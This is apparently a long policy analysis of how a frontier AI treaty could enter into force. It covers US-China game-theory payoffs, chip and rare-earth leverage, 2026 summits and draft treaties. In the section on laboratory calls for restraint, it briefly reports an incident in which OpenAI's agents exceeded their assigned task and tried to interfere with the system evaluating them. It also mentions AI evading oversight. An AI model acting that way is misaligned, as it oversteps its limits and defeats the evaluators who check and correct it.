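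Setting up institutions before a treaty takes effect may also make it easier for states to hold out. All signatories receive the monitoring data, so China, Russia and the United States get much of what the treaty offers without ratifying it. The monitoring network depends on government money, and the Brussels Times reports that funding problems now threaten it.

### A new treaty among the willing

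If one state blocks a treaty, the others are free to write a new one without that state. The new treaty binds only the states that accept it.

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in February 2016. If they did not all ratify it within two years, it could still take effect once at least six had ratified, provided those countries had at least 85 per cent of the group's combined economic output. The United States had about 60 per cent and Japan had more than 15, so either could block the agreement by not ratifying it. President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, and the agreement could no longer enter into force.

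The other eleven states signed a replacement treaty in March 2018. It kept most of the original text, suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, and dropped the requirement about economic output. It needed only six ratifications and took effect that December.

The eleven could go ahead because they gave lower tariffs only to one another, so the United States could not free ride on them. A new treaty is less attractive when the missing state would benefit anyway or could retaliate. United Nations tax talks may test this. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai 2026) describes a planned framework convention with a protocol on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The remaining countries could still agree to tax American technology companies, but they would have to be ready for retaliatory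 tariffs.

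## What the main AI powers gain or lose by joining, and what trade pressure could change

An agreement to restrain frontier AI would need both the United States and China, because their companies build the most capable models and a treaty that left out either country would leave much of the danger in place. Eleven Pacific countries, by contrast, could revive their trade agreement without the United States. Whether a participation threshold could help depends on what the American and Chinese governments expect to gain from restraint, which is disputed.

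Restraint here means slowing or pausing work on frontier AI until safety measures catch up. Racing means continuing at full speed.

### A dilemma, a coordination game or a race to be won

The most familiar description of the AI race is a prisoners' dilemma. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first, although this makes a disaster more likely for everyone. The danger grows with the number of teams and their hostility towards one another. It also grows when teams know more about each other's progress, so openness may not calm a race.

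By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That can be true in a coordination game, in which each state prefers joint restraint to racing alone, or in a prisoners' dilemma that goes on long enough for each state to punish the other's breaches, but not in a prisoners' dilemma played only once.

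Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States may lose a strategic advantage. If China restrains its developers but believes that American laboratories are advancing in secret, it has a strong reason to break the agreement. Wagman thinks the two governments can still cooperate, because neither would benefit from losing control of systems that evade oversight or build their own successors.

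American officials have more often described a race that somebody will win. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the aim was to keep as large a lead as possible over China in key technologies, as Asia Society recounts. The cover of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan included the words "Winning the Race", according to Phenomenal World (2025). In testimony to a Senate committee, David Feith praised the administration for recognising that America must win the race. A state that expects to win and keep most of the benefits may prefer the race to a truce.

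Part of this disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, sets out the two positions. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls on technology exports think that models able to build their successors without human help could give the leading country a decisive advantage, perhaps within months. Jensen Huang, who resigned in November as head of the chip designer Nvidia, sees self-improvement as another step in normal development.

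### How beliefs about danger change the game

A small model shows why people can describe the same rivalry as different games. All its numbers are illustrative. Two equal states get 10 points each if both show restraint. A state that races alone gains 4 points by pulling ahead, and the state it leaves behind loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each state that races also creates a risk of disaster, which lowers both states' expected scores by the same amount.

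| Payoff to one state | Danger of 2 points | Danger of 5 points | Danger of 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| It shows restraint alone | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Both race | 6 | 0 | −4 |

With a danger of 2 points, the game is a prisoners' dilemma, because each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. With a danger of 5, it is a coordination game, because each state does best by matching the other. With a danger of 7, each state would hold back even if its rival raced, so they would not need a treaty.

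The coordination game arises when the danger is between 4 and 6 points. A government in that range fears a disaster more than it values a lead, but it fears being left behind even more. So Martin and Kelly's view depends on a fairly high estimate of the danger. If one government puts the danger at 5 and the other at 2, the second will race, and the first will then race too.

Verification matters because a government acts on what it believes its rival is doing. With a danger of 5, a government does better on average by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. With a danger of 4.5, it has to think this is more than 75 per cent likely.

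Now suppose the winner takes most of the gains. Pulling ahead adds 20 points, falling behind subtracts 20, and the danger is 2. If the two states are equally likely to win, racing gives each 6 points on average, so they still prefer joint restraint. But a state that thinks it has a three-in-four chance of winning expects 16 points from the race, more than the 10 it gets from restraint. Its rival expects −4 and would prefer joint restraint.

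### A treaty that needs two ratifications

Suppose a treaty takes effect only if both states ratify it. With more states, one can gain by refusing if the others would go ahead anyway, but with two, a refusal stops the treaty. With a danger of 2, a state that held back alone would get 2 points instead of 6, so neither could expect the other to hold back without the treaty. A state that refuses to ratify therefore gets 6 points, while one that ratifies along with its rival gets 10. Requiring both to ratify solves the problem of joining, even in a prisoners' dilemma.

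Cheating would still be a problem once the treaty is in force, because a state that raced in secret would get 12 points instead of 10. If discovery means that both states go back to racing, the cheat ends up with 6, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery is more than one in three. If pulling ahead is worth 20 points to two equal states, that chance has to be more than 82 per cent.

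In the coordination game, neither state wants to cheat while it believes the other is complying. With a threshold of two, neither government has to hold back alone while it waits for the other to ratify. If a state prefers a race it expects to win, the threshold only gives it a veto over the agreement.

In this model, a threshold can help a great deal if both governments think the danger is serious and neither expects an easy victory. If they think the danger is small, they also need inspections or penalties. Governments have to guess at the payoffs, because nobody has measured how likely an AI disaster is or how long a lead would last.

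### When trade would outweigh the lead

Linking AI to trade could add a penalty for cheating. With only two states, Barrett and Dannenberg's trade model requires that a state lose more from ending trade with the other than it gains by racing on alone. With a danger of 2, that gain is 2 points, so a trade loss of 3 would be enough. It would also lower the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating from 33 to 22 per cent. But if pulling ahead is worth 20 points, a state gains 18 by racing alone, and the same trade loss would only lower the necessary chance of discovery from 82 to 72 per cent.

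The size of the actual trade loss is disputed but not trivial. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warns that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power for the rest of the century might still accept that loss.

Unlike ordinary tariffs, restrictions on the inputs to AI also reduce what a state gains by racing. Suppose a state without foreign chips could gain only 1 point instead of 4 by pulling ahead. With a danger of 2, it would get 9 points by racing alone and 10 from joint restraint, so it would no longer want to race alone.

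In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose a bargain based on this kind of pressure. They expect China to reject any deal on the pace of AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", which means holding back China's AI development, to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Under that deal, both would accept a slower pace, and China would avoid the throttling.

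This is close to Barrett's approach, provided that the pressure ends when China joins. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others argue instead that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too, and should therefore tighten controls on chips and computing power. These controls would hold China back whether or not it signed an agreement, so they might make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they would give China no new reason to sign.

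The proposal also does not solve the problem that a deal slowing both countries equally from where they stand today would preserve the American lead. China would accept such a deal only if refusing meant being throttled, and that was worse than staying behind.

### Which states an agreement would need

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they lead in open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) anyone can download. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

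The gap in computing power is wider. Rhodium Group projects that the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 will be seven times the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad, if the United States lets them rent from its big cloud companies. The projected ratio rises to twelve if the United States strictly enforces its controls.

Neither the United States nor China makes the most advanced chips alone. The United States leads in designing them, but American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* lists Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea among the allies whose firms have a decisive advantage in the machinery and factories needed to produce them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says that leading AI research takes place in only a few countries, such as China, France, Britain and the United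 States, but that many others have plans that depend on access to computing power. It describes Malaysia as on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026.

| States | Role in frontier AI | What an agreement would lack without them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Strongest models, most computing power, chip design | Its main subject, and most of its trade pressure |
| China | Closest rival, leading downloadable models, its own chip industry | Any assurance for the United States |
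| Taiwan, South Korea | Advanced chip factories | Control over the supply of chips |
| Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Chipmaking machinery | Control over who can build new factories |
| Britain, France | Leading research | Assurance that work would not move there |
| Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and others | Data centres | Control over rented computing power |

The key states in the strict sense are the United States and China, because restraint by other countries can't substitute for theirs. The chip suppliers are also necessary if the agreement depends on withholding chips. Countries with data centres matter mostly because restricted AI work could move there, and they may join once the two largest powers and the suppliers have.

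Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but including it in a treaty is legally difficult because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to its ratifying as one. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", which gives drafters a precedent for including it without calling it a state.

### Chips that the buyer may not want

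The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties served the interests of the members that imposed it, prevented leakage, and left non-parties little room to retaliate by restricting the same trade. Trade restrictions on AI only partly share these features.

A threat to withhold advanced chips would put less pressure on China if it is already choosing not to buy them. The best chip that China may buy under an American licence is Nvidia's H200, the top model of the previous generation. A speaker at a briefing by the American think tank CFR called it six times better than the best chip then available to China, which suggests strong leverage. But Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of them while it built its own industry, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*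 (2026).

China's government and its companies may want different things. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes Chinese companies seeking high-end American computing power while their government pursues self-sufficiency. It argues that strict controls would slow China's AI development but hardly speed up its push for self-sufficiency, because China already expects the United States to cut it off at any time. If so, a chip ban would still hurt China despite that push.

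The ban on chip exports has both advantages and disadvantages for the countries that impose it. It slows a rival, which many American officials want anyway, so their threat to impose it is believable. But chip companies lose sales, whereas the makers of CFCs were best placed to sell the substitutes. The Steady State and Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, accept that export controls sacrifice commercial opportunities, and complain that the administration has relaxed them to suit business interests. An agreement on restraint could add to this business pressure, because if American laboratories slowed down and bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have more reason to look for customers abroad.

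Chips also reach Chinese users despite American restrictions. The Singapore firm Megaspeed came under investigation on suspicion of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department delayed action against it for months, although Bessent and others wanted to move sooner. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia to its list of restricted firms only on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with one of Megaspeed's executives.

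### The machines that make chips

Chipmaking tools may be a stronger point of pressure. Tech Policy Press calls them perhaps the most genuine chokepoint in the technology competition. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has none. It has used older machines to make 7-nanometre chips and reportedly 5-nanometre ones, but only a small share of the 5-nanometre chips are usable, and they are expensive to make.

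These machines are large, few and hard to smuggle, so leakage is less of a problem. But a ban works slowly, because factories keep running with the machines they already have. A country denied new ones can also invest in alternatives. Tech Policy Press observes that people who expected export restrictions to preserve a capability gap have repeatedly been too optimistic.

Rhodium Group's projections suggest how much depends on China's own factories. The table shows how many times larger American computing power would be than the total available to Chinese firms.

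| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and rental | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls preserve a larger lead in either case. But if Chinese production grows quickly, the lead falls from twelve times to five times in three years. The United States would therefore do better to bargain with these controls while they are still effective, and China has a reason to wait.

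### Computing power for rent

Until November 2026, Chinese developers that could not buy American chips could still use them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A Commerce Department rule issued that month closed this loophole, added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

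Renting out chips suits a treaty better than selling them, because a supplier can't take back chips it has sold but can end a rental contract at once if the customer's government breaks the agreement. It can restore access just as quickly if the government complies. Renting also keeps the revenue with companies in the countries that would have to impose the penalty.

That fits part of Huang's case against tight controls, which is that they would make China self-reliant and the United States would lose the chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. A country can only threaten to withhold something it still supplies. If it has already banned everything, it can offer to lift the ban, but the other government has to believe that it will. China may refuse to depend on a service that a rival can turn off, which weakens the argument. The arrangement would also do little about leakage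 unless data-centre hosts such as Malaysia enforced it.

### Closing markets to uncertified countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, rather than companies, that met them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions, and a country might have to adopt both bans to be certified. The plan borrowed from bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules.

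The import ban would let countries without advanced chips apply pressure, because almost every country imports goods. It would also protect companies that follow the rules from cheaper competitors that do not, as Montreal's ban did. The problem is enforcement, as it was with goods made using CFCs. AI used to design a shirt or schedule a factory leaves no trace in the product. As more companies use AI, the ban would come close to stopping all trade with an uncertified country, making the threat less credible.

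Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a unilateral US rule that divided countries into three groups for access to AI chips and model weights: close allies, countries under arms embargoes such as China and Russia, and everyone else. The Trump administration dropped it shortly before companies had to comply. Because the groups depended largely on a country's relations with the United States, China could not have moved to a better group by restraining its AI developers. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country that had not joined could escape the import ban by complying with the protocol's limits.

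### Rare earths and other ways to hit back

An AI agreement differs most from the Montreal Protocol in the potential for retaliation. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other products. When China restricted exports of several of them in April 2025, some carmakers had to stop production. In October 2025 it announced much wider restrictions, then suspended them for a year under a trade truce. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted companies.

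That exchange suggests that China can make the United States withdraw a technology control. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption is reshaping American strategy and has given China leverage. Rhodium Group likewise expects that concern about retaliation will help keep the United States from committing to either strict controls or open trade.

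The rare-earth restrictions also show that trade pressure can work in both directions. An agreement might have to keep the United States in as well as China, though discussions of chip controls usually assume that China is the reluctant state. Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the United States if it refused to join, but they rely on it for their defence, and McFaul notes that disentangling the chip industry would hurt firms in friendly countries, starting with Taiwan's. Pressure on the United States would therefore have to come from China, whose most effective measure, the rare-earth restrictions, is unrelated to AI.

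Like Montreal's ban, trade measures on AI might work best on the smaller players, which in this case are the countries that host data centres or train smaller models. The United States and China can hurt each other badly, so a threat from one is more likely to give the other a further reason to accept a deal than to decide whether it accepts.

### From the laboratories to the summits

The heads of AI companies began to call for restraint in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier" after an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Under his proposal, as Wagman summarises it, companies would act first on their own, then with governments, and finally at a global level that includes China. Goldstein and Salib report that by early October the leaders of OpenAI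 and xAI had also called for slowing down.

A company's appeal does not bind its government. Wagman adds that scepticism was reasonable, because a company that leads a race may have commercial reasons to want it to slow.

Governments moved more cautiously. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI as part of their trade consultations before President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the visit brought no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

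Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That restricts one use of AI but not the development of more capable models. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), but he also said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. Xi called for cooperation on safety and keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

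Other efforts have gone ahead without the United States and China. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that neither power signed and that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits. Two weeks after the call was signed, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight.

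On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more specific agreement, in which laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that developers could easily game that measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

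The proposal is for companies, but governments could adapt it to the problem of second place. A common limit on capability would let the follower catch up while the leader waited, whereas slowing both equally would preserve the gap between them. A leader that wants to stay ahead would therefore find the limit harder to accept than the slowdown.

### Two governments waiting for each other

Each government can point to the other's behaviour as a reason not to hold back. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. To Beijing, that sounds like a promise to keep racing. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggested the same, and new chip restrictions had come out only days before.

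China is investing in its own chips and avoiding reliance on American ones, which makes sense if it expects those restrictions to last. American officials then see a rival catching up and conclude that they have less time, which strengthens the case for tighter controls. Both governments may be responding reasonably to what they expect. In the illustrative model with a danger of 4.5, two governments would both race if each thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the other would hold back, even though both would prefer a truce.

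Better information could raise that confidence, but only about what each government can observe. Wagman therefore suggests that governments agree on when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs appeared and safeguards were not ready, both governments would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be likely enough to be discovered, and damaging enough to the cheater, that governments are better off complying.

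If restrictions began only when agreed warning signs appeared, a government that thinks the danger is low could also join without conceding that it is high, since it would expect the restrictions never to begin. Its rival would still have to trust it to comply if the signs did appear. By then a lead might be worth more than ever, and the temptation to carry on would be strongest.

The next chance to change expectations will come soon. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December, and their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

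## Entry-into-force options for a frontier AI agreement

Researchers have drafted treaties on frontier AI, some with detailed definitions and inspection rules. These drafts cover members' duties far more fully than who must join before those duties begin.

### What the existing texts provide

The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. The draft would halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The limit is strict enough that it would have barred the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as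 much computation as the ban would allow.

MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft agreement as a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later. An Executive Council that "initially consists of" those two countries would govern the agreement, and each could veto the council's decisions. The *Summary* covers all fifteen articles but does not mention a participation threshold.

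The draft is much more specific about non-parties. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and Article I adds that "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties". Article X encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries. Article XII would allow sanctions against a state trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on its facilities. Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a non-party would have made no such promise and might well retaliate.

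*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets deadlines that run from the day the treaty takes effect. For example, members would have to move large groups of AI chips to declared sites within "120 days of the Treaty entering into force". But no article specifies which states, or how many, must ratify the treaty. Sales of AI chips to non-parties would face "a presumption of denial".

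If governments adopted that text unchanged, the default rule of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply, and every state that had negotiated the treaty would have to consent before it entered into force. A treaty negotiated only by the United States and China would need the consent of both, while one negotiated at a United Nations conference could give more than a hundred governments a veto.

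*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty in which the condition is a level of danger, not a number of members. Developers would need audits for any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would carry out some of the audits. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". The paper says that "states parties would need to include the US and China", but its proposal has no clause that would delay entry into force until both had joined.

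A treaty could combine this condition with a participation threshold. Governments may find it easier to promise a pause that might never be necessary, which is also the appeal of Wagman's warning signs. But the condition would be harder to judge than a count of ratifications, because governments would have to agree on what makes a risk unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The United States and China would then have to trust each other's findings.

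Governments have adopted one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which dates from 17 May 2024. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention needs ratification by "at least five signatories, including three Council of Europe members". It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since those ratifications.

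The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention after Albania signed in June. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe dates to 15 May 2026. The convention needs four more ratifications, and at least three must come from Council of Europe member states because the Union is not a member. Fifteen member states have signed. Even if enough of them ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027, almost three years after its adoption.

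The United States has signed the convention and China has not. The convention deals with how people use AI and does not limit the capabilities of new models, so it would not stop a race between them. But its slow progress shows that even a threshold of five can take years to meet.

### The United States and China alone

With a threshold of two, either the United States or China can block the agreement, and neither is bound by it until both have ratified. Verifying compliance is harder. Scher and colleagues would require American and Chinese inspectors to be on site for every training run above the monitoring level and to approve it. Both governments would also receive all the information the agreement's technical body collected.

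Once the agreement took effect, developers elsewhere could catch up with both countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before the next developer did. These rough estimates, based on a comparison of models in 2025, suggest that an agreement could start with two members but would need more to last.

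The draft relies on American and Chinese influence to bring in almost every other country. New members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and reluctant states might face sanctions. But amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed on them, so other states could not prevent changes and could end up bound by rules quite different from those they accepted when they joined. The draft that accompanies the book protects new members better, since it has a council of fifteen and lets any party reject an amendment, but 190 governments could not agree on changes as quickly as two.

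If the United States or China refused to ratify, there would be no agreement, and other governments would have to write a new one.

### A list of required states

A longer list of required states would leave fewer important states outside, but each state on it would have a veto. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers an agreement signed by China and all 32 members of NATO, though it does not suggest that all of them should have to ratify. If each government independently had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 33 would do so would be only 18 per cent. If only the United States and China had to ratify, it would be 90 per cent.

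That group also leaves out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. A shorter list could name the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. On the same assumption, there would be a 77 per cent chance that all five ratify.

Taiwan could take part without being on the list. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by its principles. It allows nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. A participation clause could require that arrangement to be in place before any limits took effect, which would avoid the question of whether Taiwan can ratify as a state.

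A list of required states protects early ratifiers until the last state on it has joined, and nobody can dispute whether the condition has been met. But one state's refusal would keep the treaty out of force however many others ratified, as refusals have done with the nuclear test ban. The list could also become outdated before the treaty took effect if a new country caught up with the leaders. Drafters could set a deadline for the chip suppliers to ratify, after which the states that had ratified could decide to bring the treaty into force without a missing supplier. Extending that option to the United States or China would remove the protection each needs against being bound while the other is not.

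### A share of the world's computing power

To enter into force, the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols needed parties that accounted for a set share of the activity being restricted. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent is a share of computing power. Scher and colleagues use a suitable unit, the H100-equivalent, which compares the speed of any group of chips with that of a single Nvidia H100.

Suppose the United States had 70 per cent of the world's computing power, China 10 per cent and all other countries 20 per cent. These shares are illustrative, but the seven-to-one ratio between the United States and China matches Rhodium Group's projection for 2027 if Chinese firms can keep renting from American cloud companies.

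| Threshold | Possible without the United States? | Possible without China? | Possible with only the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 85% | No | Yes | No |
| 95% | No | No | No |

China's ratification is necessary only if the threshold is above 90 per cent. At 95 per cent, any group of smaller countries with a combined share of more than 5 per cent could also block the treaty. This method understates China's importance, which comes more from the quality of its models than from the number of its chips. Finke estimates that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones.

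The United States could protect itself by waiting for China to ratify first, since the treaty could not enter into force until American computing power counted toward the threshold. The threshold would then work much like a requirement that both countries ratify, except that it would also create a dispute over chip counts.

That dispute could be serious. Scher and colleagues would count chips from sales records, compulsory reports, satellite images and electricity use. They think satellites can spot sites with more than 10,000 H100s, but smaller sites are easier to hide. They also expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips. In the example, if China concealed all its chips, the American share of the known total would rise from 70 to 78 per cent. The United States alone would then meet a 75 per cent threshold, and the treaty could bind it without any other country.

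Drafters could limit this problem by writing agreed figures into the treaty, as the Kyoto Protocol's negotiators did with emissions. But figures for computing power would soon be out of date.

### A small first group that widens

A group of willing countries could start an agreement with a threshold of five or ten members, so that neither the United States nor China could block it from taking effect. Members would lose little by reporting incidents to one another. But if they halted their own advanced AI research, they could lose companies and researchers to countries that did not, while the strongest American and Chinese models continued to improve.

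The group would attract others only if each new member gave the countries still outside more reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives. A group without the United States or China would have few advanced chips to share, though it could control access to its own markets. The European Union's AI Act already bars systems that break its rules from the EU market. Such a law can influence an American or Chinese company even if its government never joins a treaty. But the company can withdraw a product from that market and continue developing it elsewhere.

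Members' laws and reports would be fairly easy to check, but their inspectors would see little of frontier AI development. If a key state stayed out, the members could continue with their own rules but would have no direct way to limit the most capable models.

### Reporting first and limits later

Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their agreement, which they present as one possible scenario and not as a recommendation. The United States and China begin by issuing a joint declaration and tracking chips within their own borders. They then exchange confidential annual reports and warn each other before large training runs. Next, they test inspection methods and negotiate limits before putting the full agreement into effect.

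A single treaty could include several of these steps, each with its own participation threshold, much as the Kigali Amendment has a separate threshold for its trade rules. For example:

- After ten ratifications, members would report their large data centres and training runs, share warnings about incidents and accept inspections.
- Limits on training would begin once the United States and China had both ratified and the main chip suppliers had agreed to inspections.
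- A ban on selling AI chips to non-parties would begin on the same day as the limits.

Starting the ban any earlier would make the chip suppliers bear a cost before they knew whether the United States and China would join, while starting it years later would let non-parties stockpile chips. A country with a large stock could train powerful models long after sales had stopped. The Kigali Amendment, by contrast, could allow a long delay because its members were phasing down a product over decades.

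No single state could block the reporting stage, though the United States and China could each block the limits. Early members would risk less than under immediate limits, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. A rival that had not joined would give members nothing in return. Members could therefore share their reports only with one another, which would also give outsiders a reason to join. The nuclear test ban's monitoring data is not restricted in this way.

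The reports would also help with the later limits, because inspectors need to know where chips are before they can check how people use them. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start gathering this information before an agreement takes effect.

| Design | Who can block it | Risk to early members | Measurement and verification | If one key state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China alone | Either country | None until both ratify, then competition from outsiders | Ratification is clear, and each country inspects the other | No agreement |
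| Named list | Every state on the list | None until all ratify, then competition from fewer outsiders | Ratification is clear, but Taiwan needs a separate arrangement | No agreement, even if the others have ratified |
| Share of computing power | The United States, and China only if the threshold is very high | The treaty could bind the United States without China | States may hide chips or dispute the figures | It could start without China, but not without the United States |
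| Small first group | No single state | High if it limits development, low if it requires only reports | Members are easy to check, but have little of the frontier work | The group continues without limiting the leading models |
| Stages | No single state at first, then the United States or China | Low at first, then the same as with the United States and China alone | Early reports provide data for checking later limits | Reporting continues, but limits do not begin |

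Bringing the treaty into force in stages is the best compromise, because governments can start on the work that does not depend on both the United States and China. Staging does not make either country more willing to accept limits, and the treaty could remain at the reporting stage indefinitely.

### What changes while governments ratify

The Paris, Montreal and Kyoto agreements took between 11 and 86 months to enter into force after adoption, on top of the time governments spent negotiating them.

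AI can change a great deal in that time. Scher and colleagues point to its growing ability to complete long tasks. If the length of the tasks it can handle doubled every four months, that length would grow almost sevenfold during an 11-month delay like the Paris Agreement's, and more than thirteenfold during a 15-month delay like the Montreal Protocol's.

A limit on computation would also become less strict while governments ratified it. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow increasingly capable models.

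| Delay as long as that of | Months | Computation at adoption that 10²⁴ operations could match by entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 11 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Montreal Protocol | 15 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Kyoto Protocol | 86 | 2,600 × 10²⁴ |

The last row assumes the trend continues for seven years, which nobody can know. But even the shortest delay would almost triple what the limit allowed.

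In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately in an emergency, and the Executive Council then has thirty days to approve the change. That power would exist only once the agreement was in force. To adjust the limit before then, a treaty could include a schedule that lowered it each month after adoption, or let a preparatory commission propose new figures.

All three delays are also longer than China's current lag of about seven months, so governments might agree on terms that suit one ranking of countries and have to apply them after the ranking has changed. A leader that expected to lose its advantage might hurry to ratify, while a follower that expected to catch up might wait.

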